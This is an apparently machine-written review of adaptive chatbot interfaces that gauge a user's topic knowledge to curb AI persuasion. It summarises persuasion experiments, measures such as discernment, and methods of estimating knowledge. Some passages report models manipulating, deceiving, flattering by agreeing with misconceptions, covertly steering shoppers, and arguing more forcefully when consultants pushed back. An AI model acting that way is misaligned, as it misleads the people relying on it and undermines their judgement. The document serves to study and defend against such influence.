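# Interfaces that adapt to what a user knows in order to limit AI persuasion: warnings, confirmation steps and foregrounded evidence

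## AI persuasion and the idea of an interface that responds to user knowledge

AI persuasion is a change in a person's attitude, belief or choice caused by something an AI system said, whether or not anyone intended it. Most of these systems are large language models, the text generators behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which people consult on politics, health and money. One proposed safeguard changes the interface, the screen on which a person reads the model's answers, rather than the model. The interface estimates how much the user knows about the topic. If the estimate is low, it shows a warning, makes the user take an extra step before accepting an answer, or places the evidence where the user will see it without searching. The rationale is that people who know little about a subject have little to check a chatbot's claims against.

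Among published papers, *Can LLMs Persuade Humans with Deception?* (Yeo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to calling for an interface that responds to what users know. In its experiment with 602 people, those who knew less about a topic tended to be more vulnerable to deceptive AI-written arguments. The paper recommends interfaces that adapt to differences between users, along with safer models and better public education. Researchers have tested most parts of such an interface separately, but no published trial seems to have combined them. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) describes research on protecting users of conversational AI as scarce.

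### Persuasion, manipulation and learning

Textbook definitions of persuasion usually require intent, and *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) likewise defines it as intentional, non-coercive influence that typically works through language. This definition suits a campaign canvasser better than a chatbot, because a model can push a user towards a conclusion without being told to. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated conversations that began from ordinary requests for information or advice on Reddit, without instructing the models to persuade. An automated annotator found at least one persuasive technique in all but three of 7,657 model turns, against 63.4% of 372 human replies to the same posts. The list of techniques was broad, including "logical appeal", which almost any reasoned answer contains, and because the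 users were simulated, the study could not test whether the replies changed anyone's mind. It still shows that intent is a poor criterion for persuasion. Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, describes how 72 consultants at Boston Consulting Group tried to check GPT-4's answers during a task. The harder they pushed back, the more forcefully its replies argued for the original answer.

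*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), treats manipulation as the part of persuasion that works by getting around a person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Rational persuasion offers reasons and evidence that the person can examine and reject. Deception, which deliberately causes false beliefs, is a special case of manipulation. Coercion restricts a person's options by force, and nudging changes how the options are laid out, so a confirmation step is itself something of a nudge.

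Whether persuasion is manipulative matters morally, but it is a poor predictor of whether people will change their minds. In the public policy experiments, Akbulut and colleagues told one version of the model to use manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, and gave another version only a hidden goal. Cues appeared in 30.3% of the first version's responses and 8.8% of the second's, yet the two did not differ significantly in how often they changed participants' beliefs or actions. In the finance experiments, however, the version with explicit instructions strengthened more beliefs. An interface that reacts only to manipulative wording would still miss a good deal of influence, which is one argument for considering the user's knowledge as well as the model's text.

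AI persuasion is harder to separate from ordinary learning. Someone who learns from a chatbot what an annuity is has changed a belief because of what an AI system said. That counts as AI persuasion under the definition used here, and it is welcome. *DeliberationBench* (2026) found that conversations with language models shifted people's political beliefs in much the same way as deliberative polls, in which citizens study and discuss an issue before answering questions on it again. In *Search or Chat?* (2026), Yu and Karatoprak Ersen had 194 people learn about debated topics through a search engine or a chatbot and found no significant difference in what they learned. *Breaking Bad Financial Habits* (2026) used conversations with a model to correct financial misconceptions. A safeguard that suppressed all such influence would do harm. Whether persuasion is worth limiting depends mostly on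 whether the person ends up with a more accurate belief and could have told if the claim had been false.

### How persuasive current systems are

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest recent evidence on AI persuasion. Across four experiments, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations with either an AI model or a human, without being told which. In the attitude experiments, participants rated a British policy stance from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The AI moved ratings 8.2 points further than ordinary people did, 5.9 further than professional canvassers, and 4.6 further than elite debaters, including four world champions who had chosen the issues and researched them in advance. In the last experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to a charity. Compared with a neutral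 conversation, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence and canvassers by 6.6 pence.

The volume of text seems to explain most of the AI's advantage. The AI averaged 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over debaters with extra coaching disappeared.

By contrast, the earlier *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no clear overall difference in persuasiveness between models and humans (Hedges' g of 0.02, or one fiftieth of a standard deviation, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09). The two findings are compatible. The search for the meta-analysis ended in May 2025, its models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7, and seven of its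 twelve comparisons used a single written message with no conversation. Results also varied widely between studies. A gap of zero would mean that AI and human persuaders did about equally well, so the AI may still have persuaded people. The 2026 experiments are the better guide to present systems in long text conversations.

It is less certain how much of this carries over to daily life. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, cites a study of more than 42,000 people in which conversations moved attitudes by about 10 points on average, but notes that researchers paid the participants to talk. Outside a study, a persuader first has to get people's attention. The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, an initial AI effect of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9. Neither limit is very reassuring in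 the situations adaptive interfaces are meant for, because a person who opens a chatbot to ask a question is already attentive, and a contract they sign that afternoon still binds them after the effect fades.

Persuading people to change their views is also different from persuading them to act. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models urge 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions. Signing rose by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second. But the versions of the AI that shifted attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across fifteen experimental conditions and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies. With so few data points, the analysis could have missed a moderate correlation. Still, supplying facts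 about the issue was the best strategy for changing attitudes and the worst for gaining signatures, which is hard to reconcile with using one effect as a proxy for the other.

### The design in four steps

Ines, an invented user, is 61 and has some pension savings. A colleague has mentioned a fixed-term annuity, which was new to her. It pays an income for a set number of years and then, usually, a lump sum. She asks a chatbot whether one would suit her. The chatbot recommends it and, among several true statements, falsely says that the income is guaranteed for life.

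The first step is to estimate how much Ines knows about this kind of product, as distinct from her general education or her understanding of how AI works. The interface might ask her to rate her knowledge from 1 to 7 before it displays an answer, and she picks 2. It might instead infer her knowledge from her question, since "what is a fixed-term annuity?" suggests a beginner, while asking how the provider sets the final lump sum suggests someone more knowledgeable. A short quiz would measure her knowledge more directly, if she were willing to take it. Any of these methods can give a wrong estimate. For example, Ines may have run a payroll office for twenty years and know pension tax thoroughly without knowing this product's name.

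The next component is the trigger, the rule for when an estimate or an event should make the interface step in. For Ines it could be "self-rating of 3 or below, and the answer recommends a financial product". A low cut-off misses people who overrate themselves, while a high one interrupts nearly everybody. Working systems already have triggers, but the published examples mostly respond to something other than knowledge. The search assistant in *Seek and You Shall Find* (2026) tracks how long people stay on a page and when they submit a query, and shows its second tip after the first search. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes an interface that responds when it detects a manipulative tactic in a chatbot's reply. It interrupts once with a mandatory notice, then leaves its explanations for the user to open. Detection can also be wrong, and *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites evidence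 that a mistaken monitor can steer people away from accurate content.

In the third step, Ines sees the intervention. A warning would tell her that the answer may be wrong or one-sided. A confirmation step would withhold the quotation button until she answered a question, such as what happens to her income when the term ends. Foregrounded evidence would place the relevant line of the provider's terms next to the claim about lifetime income, which it plainly contradicts. The warning addresses her trust in the answer, the confirmation step slows her down, and the evidence gives her facts she lacks.

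The last step is to measure whether the intervention changed Ines's judgement. Her case alone can't show this, because nobody can know what she would have decided without the intervention. A trial would have to randomly assign people like her to an ordinary interface, one that shows everybody the intervention, or one that shows it only to users whose estimated knowledge is low. Comparing the first two gives the effect of the intervention, and comparing the second and third shows whether the knowledge estimate adds any benefit. The system also loses some of its effect at each step. If the estimate catches 70% of the people who need help, and the intervention prevents a third of the mistakes among those it reaches, the whole system prevents about 23% of the mistakes in the group that needs help.

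### What to measure

Studies of interfaces have often not measured users' judgement in any sense of the word. *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (2025) observes that earlier work tended to measure only trust, satisfaction and engagement. Users also cannot reliably report whether a chatbot has swayed them. In the shopping experiments of *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), fewer than one in five people could identify which products a persuading chatbot had promoted, and the figure fell to 9.5% when the model had instructions to hide its aim.

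Attitude change is the most common measure of persuasion. It is the change in a person's rating from before a conversation to after it, compared with a control group. If Ines rates the annuity's suitability at 50 before the conversation and 70 after it, her attitude has changed by 20 points. This doesn't show whether the change was justified or whether she will buy the annuity. Averaging can also hide individual changes, because a 20-point rise in one person's rating and a 20-point fall in another's cancel out.

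A switch of stance means crossing the midpoint of the scale, which makes the result easy to interpret. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 48% of people who opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, against 24–34% with the various groups of humans. But a move from 49 to 51 counts as a switch, while a move from 5 to 45 does not. A worse problem for this design is that people who have never heard of a product have no stance to switch, so a trial that reported only switches could leave out many of the users the interface is meant to protect. Akbulut and colleagues count a "flip" only among participants who began on the opposite side from the model, and group those who start at exactly 50 with the people whose beliefs can only strengthen.

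A shift in belief strength is movement further in the direction a person already leaned, such as from 60 to 90. Measuring it catches hardening that a count of switches misses, but does not show whether new evidence supports the added confidence. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) recorded both switches and shifts in strength turn by turn and found that they became rarer as conversations went on, so a single rating at the end may come long after an intervention could have helped.

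Compliance, which means choosing what the AI recommended, is closer to action. In the finance task that Akbulut and colleagues ran, people divided an imaginary £1,000 (or its local equivalent) between a stable fund and a risky one, talked to a model that favoured one of them, divided the money again, and could then stake a small bonus on their choice. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) used a quiz, where compliance means picking the answer the persuader pushed. The weakness of this measure is that it scores following good and bad advice the same, and some people would have made that choice anyway.

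Overreliance covers only the acceptance of wrong output, as when Ines believes a chatbot's false claim that her income will last for life. Measuring it requires a known correct answer, which exists for the terms of an annuity but not for most political opinions. A user who rejects everything a chatbot says also gets the best possible score, zero, despite having learned nothing.

Discernment, the rate at which people accept accurate claims minus the rate at which they accept inaccurate ones, avoids that problem. Suppose 200 people know nothing about fixed-term annuities. A chatbot accurately tells 100 of them that the income stops when the term ends, and inaccurately tells the other 100 that it lasts for life. Nobody held either belief before, so everyone who accepts a claim has been persuaded. The figures below are invented.

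| Situation | Accept accurate claim (of 100) | Accept inaccurate claim (of 100) | Total persuaded | Discernment (points) | Correct judgements (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users with some ability to tell, no intervention | 80 | 40 | 120 | 40 | 140 |
| Same users, all persuasion halved | 40 | 20 | 60 | 20 | 120 |
| Users with no ability to tell, no intervention | 60 | 60 | 120 | 0 | 100 |
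| Same users, all persuasion halved | 30 | 30 | 60 | 0 | 100 |
| First group, selective intervention | 76 | 20 | 96 | 56 | 156 |

In the first group, halving persuasion prevents 20 false beliefs and 40 true ones, so discernment drops from 40 points to 20. Discernment stays at zero for users who already could not tell the claims apart. The selective intervention in the last row prevents as many false beliefs as the blanket one, but only four true ones. It reduces persuasion by only a fifth, so measuring persuasion alone would understate its benefit.

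Real users may be closer to the third row than the first. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. This evidence is indirect, since a feeling about a whole conversation differs from a verdict on each claim, but it suggests that general suspicion would do little to help users identify inaccurate claims.

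Discernment is also an incomplete measure, because it ignores how often the chatbot is wrong. If the acceptance rates in the first two rows stay the same but 180 of the 200 people hear the inaccurate claim and only 20 hear the accurate one, halving all persuasion raises the number of correct judgements from 124 to 152, even though it also halves discernment. Indiscriminate distrust is a reasonable defence against a system that mostly misleads, but it causes more errors than it prevents when the system is usually right. A trial therefore needs to report the accuracy of the AI's claims alongside its results for users.

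## Whether people who know less are easier to persuade

An interface that steps in when a user seems to know little relies on the assumption that people with less topic knowledge are easier to mislead. For that to be true, they must change their minds more readily when an AI argues with them, and the extra change must be towards error. The second condition matters because people who know little also have the most to learn from an accurate answer. If low knowledge does not predict harm, it is a poor basis for deciding when to step in, even if the interface can estimate it perfectly.

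Much of the available evidence concerns traits that only resemble low knowledge. One is lack of conviction, which can differ between people who know equally little. Ines knows nothing about fixed-term annuities and has no firm beliefs about them, while a colleague who knows just as little is sure that every annuity pays for life. If they are AI-literate, either might remember that chatbots invent things but still not know what happens when the annuity's term ends. Age is easier to record than knowledge, conviction or AI literacy, but is only loosely related to them.

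### What theories of persuasion predict

The elaboration likelihood model, which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s, describes two routes to persuasion. On the central route, people think through the arguments. On the peripheral route, they rely on cues such as an expert tone or a long list of sources. People tend to take the central route when the topic matters to them and they are able to think about it, which depends partly on what they know. Li, Chen and Demartini (2026) explain in *The Impact of AI Generated Content on Decision Making* that opinions formed on the central route resist later change, while those formed on the peripheral route develop easily and are easy to revise.

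The model implies that the quality of an argument makes less difference to people who know little, not that they accept more of everything. A novice might dismiss a sound answer because it is short and accept a bad one because it cites four reports. An experiment can detect this low discernment only if it includes unsound arguments as well as sound ones.

Another account predicts that knowledge can make people either easier or harder to persuade. The psychologist William McGuire proposed it in the 1960s, and the political scientist John Zaller later built a theory of public opinion on a similar idea. To change someone's mind, a message has to reach and be understood by that person (reception), who then has to accept it (yielding). The chance of a change is the chance of reception multiplied by the chance of yielding. Knowledge raises the chance of reception, because informed people follow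 the news and understand it, but lowers the chance of yielding, because they can think of more objections.

Suppose k is a person's knowledge on a scale from 0 to 1, reception (the chance of taking in a message) is k, and yielding (the chance of accepting it once taken in) is 1 − k. The chance of persuasion is then k(1 − k) = 0.25 − (k − 0.5)². The squared term can only reduce the total, so persuasion peaks at 0.25 when k is 0.5. In this model, people with moderate knowledge are the easiest to persuade, and the least informed are not persuaded because they don't take in the message.

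Zaller was writing about news and campaigns, which many people never notice. Someone who asks a chatbot a question has already noticed the answer and can ask for a simpler one. If a complete novice takes in half of what a chatbot explains, so that reception is 0.5 + 0.5k, where k is the user's knowledge, then persuasion no longer peaks among people with middling knowledge.

| Knowledge (k) | Persuasion if reception is k | Persuasion if reception is 0.5 + 0.5k |
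|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

With these formulas, persuasion peaks above zero knowledge only if novices take in less than half of the message. If they take in a quarter, the peak is at k = 1/3. The numbers are invented, but they show that the premise of the adaptive interface depends on how well the chatbot explains its message. A study could also miss the pattern, because when the peak is in the middle, people at the bottom and top of the scale look equally resistant and a straight line fitted to the data is flat.

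### Conviction

Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, measured conviction by asking 304 American adults to judge 24 statements each, half of them factual claims and half opinions from a Reddit debating forum. Participants set a slider between 0 and 100, with the neutral 50 blocked, then read one AI-written response and set the slider again. Some responses contained one fact and one source, and others had at least two of each plus statistics. Their tone was hedged, neutral or emphatic. The AI was always right about the factual claims, although participants did not know this. It was equally likely to support or oppose a participant's view on the opinions.

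Detailed responses in a neutral tone, which the researchers class as medium confidence, influenced people most. Ratings moved towards the AI's position by an average of 15.6 points after neutral responses, 13.2 after emphatic ones and 10.6 after hedged ones. Extra detail added about 3.7 points and made people more likely to switch sides. Emphatic responses moved ratings further than hedged ones but did not make people detectably more likely to switch.

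People with weaker conviction, meaning a first rating closer to 50, switched more often and shifted further (β = −0.89 and −3.11, respectively, for stronger conviction). Differences in detail and tone also affected them more. The elaboration likelihood model would predict roughly this pattern if weak conviction reflects little prior thought, although the extra detail included real evidence as well as the appearance of it.

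Part of the conviction effect comes from how the scale works. People who start near the midpoint need only a small move to switch sides. They also have more room to move when the AI agrees with them, since someone who starts at 55 can move 45 points further and someone who starts at 95 can move only 5. The regression adjusts for whether participants thought the AI agreed with them, but has no term for how this changes the room they have left. The coefficients therefore overstate the psychological part of the difference by an unknown amount.

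Participants misread which side the AI had taken in 9.8% of trials, and then moved against its actual position 75% of the time, compared with 13% when they read it correctly. Participants with weaker conviction misread the AI slightly more often, yet they still moved more overall, which suggests that yielding (accepting the message) mattered more here than reception (understanding it). The sample was well placed to understand the messages, since 84.7% had at least a bachelor's degree and the researchers excluded ten people who scored below 50% on the fact-checking task.

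These results do not show that weak conviction puts people at risk, because on the factual claims every move towards the AI was a move towards the truth. The share of correct judgements rose from 63.3% to 80.0%. Wu and colleagues cite work by Danry and colleagues in which misleading AI explanations were more persuasive than accurate ones, but their own experiment did not include misleading explanations, which are what a safeguard has to deal with.

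### Self-rated knowledge

The three experiments in *Breaking Bad Financial Habits* come closer to measuring topic knowledge, because participants rated their own financial sophistication. They also rated ten common misconceptions about investing from −100 to 100, without being told they were misconceptions. Each person then discussed the one they endorsed most strongly. In the first experiment, GPT-4o argued against it using reasons supplied by finance professors. Belief in the misconception fell by about 30 points more than belief in a neutral statement the person had also discussed with a chatbot, such as "Cats are better pets than dogs".

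People who rated themselves below average moved 22.92 points further towards the truth than those who rated themselves above average, once the analysis adjusted for conviction. Without that adjustment, the gap was 16.69 points and not statistically significant. The comparison left out everyone who rated themselves as average, so it could not show whether they moved the most.

Less sophisticated participants also found the chatbot more credible. In a separate analysis, this difference in credibility accounted for roughly a third of the link between sophistication and belief change. That fits the peripheral route to persuasion, but participants rated the chatbot after the conversation, so being persuaded may have made it seem more credible.

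Because the model was instructed to correct a misconception, greater persuasion meant greater benefit. An interface that made the less sophisticated half more resistant to the chatbot would have reduced the benefit to the people who gained most. But the second experiment, with 721 participants, shows that chatbots can also strengthen misconceptions. Among participants who discussed their misconception with a model instructed to stay neutral, 27.6% increased their belief in it by at least 5 points, compared with 10.8% of those who did an unrelated task. GPT-4o was inconsistent about several of the misconceptions and sometimes agreed with them. The analysis of these increases adjusted for initial belief and the statement discussed but not for sophistication, so it is unknown whether less knowledgeable people were harmed more.

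Evidence on conviction is also mixed. When the model in the financial experiment argued against a misconception, people who held it more strongly moved further, by about 0.6 points for each extra point of initial belief compared with the unrelated task. Wu and colleagues found that people with stronger views moved less. The studies' designs may explain much of this difference. The model in the financial experiment opposed every participant, so strong believers had the most room to move. In Wu and colleagues' study, the AI often agreed with people who were already near the end of the scale and had little room to move further. Stronger conviction can therefore predict more or less movement, depending on whether the AI argues or agrees.

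#### Matching answers to the user's level

In the third experiment, the researchers varied how difficult the chatbot's arguments were. Participants rated their own knowledge on a seven-point scale, from much less than most investors to among the most knowledgeable. One group received arguments at their own level, which for the lowest rating meant avoiding even words such as "stocks" and "bonds". Another group received arguments well above their level, full of graduate finance terms such as "Fama-French five-factor loadings". A third received arguments well below their level.

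Arguments matched to the participant's level reduced belief in the misconception by 54.39 points. Arguments below that level reduced it by 28.65 points less than matched ones, and participants found them less convincing and the AI less competent. Arguments above that level reduced belief by an estimated 12.53 points more than matched ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

This last result doesn't fit the reception account well. The mismatched groups had to be at least three bands away from the level of the arguments, so on a seven-band scale only people who rated themselves average or lower could receive the graduate-level version. They almost certainly didn't follow all of it, yet their views moved at least as far. Perhaps the technical vocabulary made the chatbot seem like an expert, which made up for what people failed to understand. If so, novices are at risk from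 answers they can't follow as well as from answers that explain things smoothly.

The result for simple arguments is less certain. Under the same three-band rule, only people who rated themselves average or higher could receive them, and in the first experiment such people changed their views less anyway. The analysis also kept only 44% of the matched group, compared with 80% of those who received simple arguments, mainly because it required at least three relevant messages from the matched group. The people who remained in that group may have been unusually engaged.

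Even so, the finding offers another explanation for the gap in the first experiment, where the chatbot was instructed to use simple language that an average person would understand. More sophisticated participants may have changed their views less because the arguments seemed too basic, rather than because their knowledge helped them find flaws. The arguments were correct, so participants who resisted them were making a mistake.

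#### Students and chemistry

Li and colleagues compared self-rated knowledge with an outside indicator of knowledge. Their 30 participants were university students, half of them in chemical or environmental engineering. Each considered eight public controversies, four of which, such as the effects of long-lasting industrial chemicals, required some knowledge of chemistry. For each topic, they stated a view, read five short texts written by people or by AI, and said whether they had changed their mind. They could not ask a chatbot questions.

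Students who rated a topic as more familiar were less likely to change their opinion about it (β = −0.489). Each extra point on the five-point scale cut the odds of a change by about 39%. This agrees with the financial experiment. But in the interviews that followed, students without a chemistry background struggled to follow the technical texts, relied on the conclusions and tended to keep their first opinion. Li and colleagues therefore conclude that people change their minds less on topics that need expertise, as the reception account would predict for novices facing hard material.

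The significant predictors in the published model do not include whether a topic required chemistry, but with only 30 students, the study could have missed a sizeable effect. The researchers had also checked the texts for accuracy, so the experiment could not show whether chemists were better at rejecting false ones. Some of the chemists said in interviews that they could check claims quickly for themselves, which is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

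### Unfamiliar topics and AI literacy

In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) invented a subject so that participants would have no prior knowledge of it. They told 407 British adults about Harborview, a fictional city planning a flood-barrier system, and about experts who wanted to set money aside for the project's risks. Participants approved or rejected this budget and rated their confidence in the experts' evaluation from 0 to 100. They then questioned an assistant built on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. Afterwards, they decided on the budget and rated their confidence again.

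After talking to the assistant, between 54% and 60% of those who had approved the budget rejected it, while only 9.5% of those who had rejected it approved it. No group decided twice without talking to the assistant, so some of the changes may reflect second thoughts, but that would hardly explain such a lopsided result. In the simplest reception model, people who know nothing about a topic can't be persuaded at all. That model clearly fails when a chatbot supplies the background itself, in short bullet points, and people can see a list of suggested questions.

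The experiment had no expert participants, so it can't show that novices are easier to persuade than experts. It varied whether the assistant was neutral or warm, with greetings, praise and emojis, and whether it explained its arguments plainly or related them to the participant's work, studies or hobbies. The plain, neutral version reduced confidence in the experts most. Warmth alone weakened this effect by 7.16 points and personal references alone by 7.06, but with both, the effect was about as large as in the plain, neutral version. None of these differences detectably changed the decision about the budget. If novices rely on peripheral cues, friendliness doesn't seem to be one that reliably persuades them.

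Participants rated their familiarity with seven AI-related items as a measure of AI literacy. Those with higher ratings trusted the assistant's competence less, yet were more likely to reject the budget after the assistant argued against it (β = 0.176). This counts as compliance under a broad definition that includes acting in line with an argument. Their attitudes did not shift detectably more, as measured by loss of confidence in the experts (β = 0.082, p = 0.22).

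Yazan and colleagues suggest that such people may overrate their ability to judge an AI's advice, or may follow it strategically without thinking highly of it. They also cite research by Tully and colleagues in which people who scored lower on an objective test of AI literacy were more receptive to AI. Receptiveness to AI in general differs from following one assistant's argument, but the contrast suggests that self-ratings partly capture confidence. An adaptive interface should not treat someone's ease with AI as evidence that they can judge its claims about pensions or flood defences.

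### Age and cognitive ability

Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, studied 56 people aged 19 to 28 and 74 people aged 65 to 83. Participants judged two versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can save five people by sacrificing one, by pulling a switch or pushing a man off a footbridge. ChatGPT then produced an argument against each judgement. About 32% of participants reversed their judgement in the switch case and 37% in the footbridge case.

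Older people's ratings moved significantly further in the switch case, and they tended to reverse their judgements more often. In the footbridge case, older people with lower scores on a standard intelligence test were more likely to switch to ChatGPT's position. Across the whole sample, lower initial confidence and finding the decision difficult also predicted greater influence, but trust in AI and experience with language models did not.

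These results concern age, cognitive ability and confidence. They provide little evidence about topic knowledge, because moral dilemmas have no factual answer to know. The age comparison is also harder to interpret because all of the younger participants were students, while the older ones came from a random sample of residents and had more varied schooling. The researchers calculated that their main analysis could reliably detect only large differences between the age groups, with odds of reversal about three and a half times as high in one as in the other. They had not registered their hypotheses in advance and describe the tests as exploratory.

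Age may thus be a weak clue to who is easily influenced, but using it would misclassify many people. A retired actuary, for example, knows more about annuities than most students do. *Persuasion at Play* (Borah, Mihalcea and Pérez-Rosas, 2025) also reported that older, rural and female participants judged news claims less accurately after reading AI arguments, but with only two people per demographic group in that condition, the comparison provides almost no evidence.

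### How good a marker low knowledge is

People who rate their own knowledge of a topic as low seem to change their views somewhat more when an AI argues with them. It is much less clear whether they are more likely to end up believing something false, because that outcome was rarely possible in the experiments above.

| Study | Trait measured | Who moved more | Accuracy of what the AI argued |
|---|---|---|---|
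| Wu and colleagues | Conviction | People with weaker conviction | Always accurate on facts; opinions had no right answer |
| *Breaking Bad Financial Habits*, first experiment | Self-rated knowledge | People with lower self-ratings | The model argued against misconceptions |
| Li and colleagues | Self-rated knowledge | People less familiar with the topic | Researchers had checked the texts |
| Yazan and colleagues | Self-rated AI literacy | People with higher AI literacy, in decisions only | No right answer |
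| Tamura and colleagues | Age, cognitive ability, conviction | Older people in one dilemma; people with lower confidence | No right answer |

None of the researchers in these experiments tried to persuade people of a factual falsehood or used a test of topic knowledge to predict who would be persuaded. The most relevant evidence for the premise is therefore the experiment by Yeo and colleagues, in which less knowledgeable people tended to be more vulnerable to deceptive arguments. This is only one experiment, but its result is what we would expect from the elaboration likelihood model, and it makes the premise plausible.

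A real difference between group averages can still be a poor guide to individuals. In the first financial experiment, dividing people into those below and above average in self-rated sophistication explained 1.6% of the variation in how far they moved. If the two groups were the same size and their movements followed a bell curve, a random person from the less sophisticated group would have moved further than a random person from the other group about 57 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. Adding conviction to the analysis raised the explained variation to 13%, so how firmly people held the belief predicted their movement better than how much they claimed to know. A test of topic knowledge might predict it better than a self-rating. To find out, researchers would need to test people across the whole range of knowledge, including the middle, and then measure their discernment. If the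 premise is right, people with less knowledge should show less discernment.

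## Estimating what a user knows from self-ratings, queries and conversation

Even if people who know little about a topic are worse at judging what a chatbot tells them, an adaptive interface can only help them if it can identify them, often from a single typed question. Mistaking a novice for an expert is more serious than the reverse, because the novice gets an ordinary chatbot with no protection, while the expert only sees an unnecessary warning. An estimator that classifies most people correctly can therefore still fail if the people it misclassifies are mostly novices.

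### Asking users to rate themselves

The simplest method is to ask for a self-rating and treat everyone at or below a cut-off as a novice. Schott, Hienert and colleagues (2026), in *I don't know anything about laptops!*, asked 251 people to rate their knowledge of laptops from 1 to 7 and counted those who answered 1 to 4 as novices. They chose that cut-off because it had split an earlier sample of 135 people almost in half. A cut-off chosen this way identifies people who rate themselves lower than others do, but those who know too little to judge an answer could be a tenth of users or nearly all of them, depending on the topic.

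The answer also depends on how broad the question is. Ines might rate her knowledge of pensions at 6 because of her years in payroll, but her knowledge of fixed-term annuities at only 2. *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?* (Zell and Krizan, 2014) combined 22 meta-analyses that compared people's ratings of their own abilities with test scores, grades or supervisors' assessments. The average correlation was 0.29, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Individual meta-analyses ranged from 0.09 for nonverbal skills to 0.63 for language competence. Narrow questions produced higher correlations than broad ones, which is a good reason to ask Ines about the product itself. Familiar tasks also produced higher correlations than unfamiliar ones, so self-ratings are likely to be less accurate on topics that are new to the user, where the interface most needs them.

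For self-rated knowledge in particular, the correlation was 0.27. If ratings and test scores both follow a bell curve, about 59 out of 100 people in the less knowledgeable half would also be in the half with the lower self-ratings, compared with 50 by chance. A correlation also doesn't show whether people rate themselves too high overall. If everyone added two points to an accurate rating, the correlation would stay the same, but a cut-off of 3 would miss most of the people it should catch.

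Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2011), in *Are self-assessments reliable indicators of topic knowledge?*, are more positive about self-ratings. They gave 40 people tasks about genomics and built a separate measure of each person's knowledge from the medical thesaurus terms used to index relevant documents. Self-ratings correlated with this measure in the expected direction, although individuals varied considerably, and Cole and colleagues argue that self-assessment is generally valid. Yet Kostric, Gadiraju and Balog (2026), in *RecQuest*, cite the same paper when they call self-assessments unreliable. A researcher comparing two large groups can use self-ratings because many of the individual errors cancel out, but an interface that has to judge a single user can't rely on this.

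### Novices who overrate themselves

Random errors in self-ratings would make an interface miss some novices and flag some experts. Overconfidence among novices is worse because it makes the interface miss more novices. Karatjas (2013), in *Comparing college students' self-assessment of knowledge in organic chemistry*, surveyed students after their exams and found that those who had done well predicted their scores accurately, while those who had done badly were far off.

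Arithmetic explains part of this pattern. A student who scores 20% has much more room to guess too high than too low, so low scorers would overestimate on average even if every student guessed at random. The pattern therefore doesn't prove that ignorance keeps people from noticing their ignorance. Whatever the cause, an interface that relies on self-ratings will miss the people who overestimate what they know.

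Kostric and colleagues compared self-ratings with a knowledge test. Participants rated themselves novice, intermediate or expert on bicycles, laptops, digital cameras, running shoes and smartwatches. Each person then judged 30 factual statements about one assigned product, which ChatGPT had written and human experts had checked. The answers ran from "definitely true" to "definitely false", with "I don't know" in the middle. Unlike a self-rating, this scale separates people who realise they don't know from people who are sure and wrong. Self-ratings correlated only weakly with test scores, and some people who called themselves intermediate or expert did badly.

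To decide whether to trust tests or self-ratings, Kostric and colleagues looked at how people did in a shopping game. Each participant read a short story, such as one about a volunteer who photographs birds, then talked to a chatbot to find the product that fitted it best. Across 515 conversations, 39.3% of participants succeeded. The top fifth on the test succeeded slightly more often than the bottom fifth (40.4% against 35.9%), but self-described novices succeeded more often than self-described experts (44.4% against 36.4%). Kostric and colleagues see this as an example of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who lack a skill also lack the means to notice, and they recommend relying on tests.

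Their evidence for this is weaker than they suggest. A fifth of 515 is about 103 people, and a gap of 4.5 points between two groups of that size could easily arise by chance. The chatbot also had access to the hidden product and framed its answers to steer people towards it, so people who asked more questions may have received more hints. The game provides little evidence for trusting either self-ratings or the test.

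A test is hard to fit into a chatbot. Few people who want one answer about annuities will judge 30 statements first. A quiz of three true-or-false statements would be short enough, but someone who guessed would have a one-in-eight chance of getting all three right. An "I don't know" option would identify some guessers, but not people who are confidently wrong about the topic and happen to be right about those three statements.

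#### Self-ratings after talking to an AI

Talking to a chatbot may change how people rate their knowledge. *Self-Assessment of Knowledge* (2010), the meta-analysis that produced the correlation of 0.27, covers education and workplace training rather than AI. Learners' self-ratings correlated more strongly with their motivation and satisfaction than with what they had learned, even when they had practised rating themselves and received feedback. If the same is true of chatbot users, a pleasant conversation could raise Ines's rating without adding much to her knowledge.

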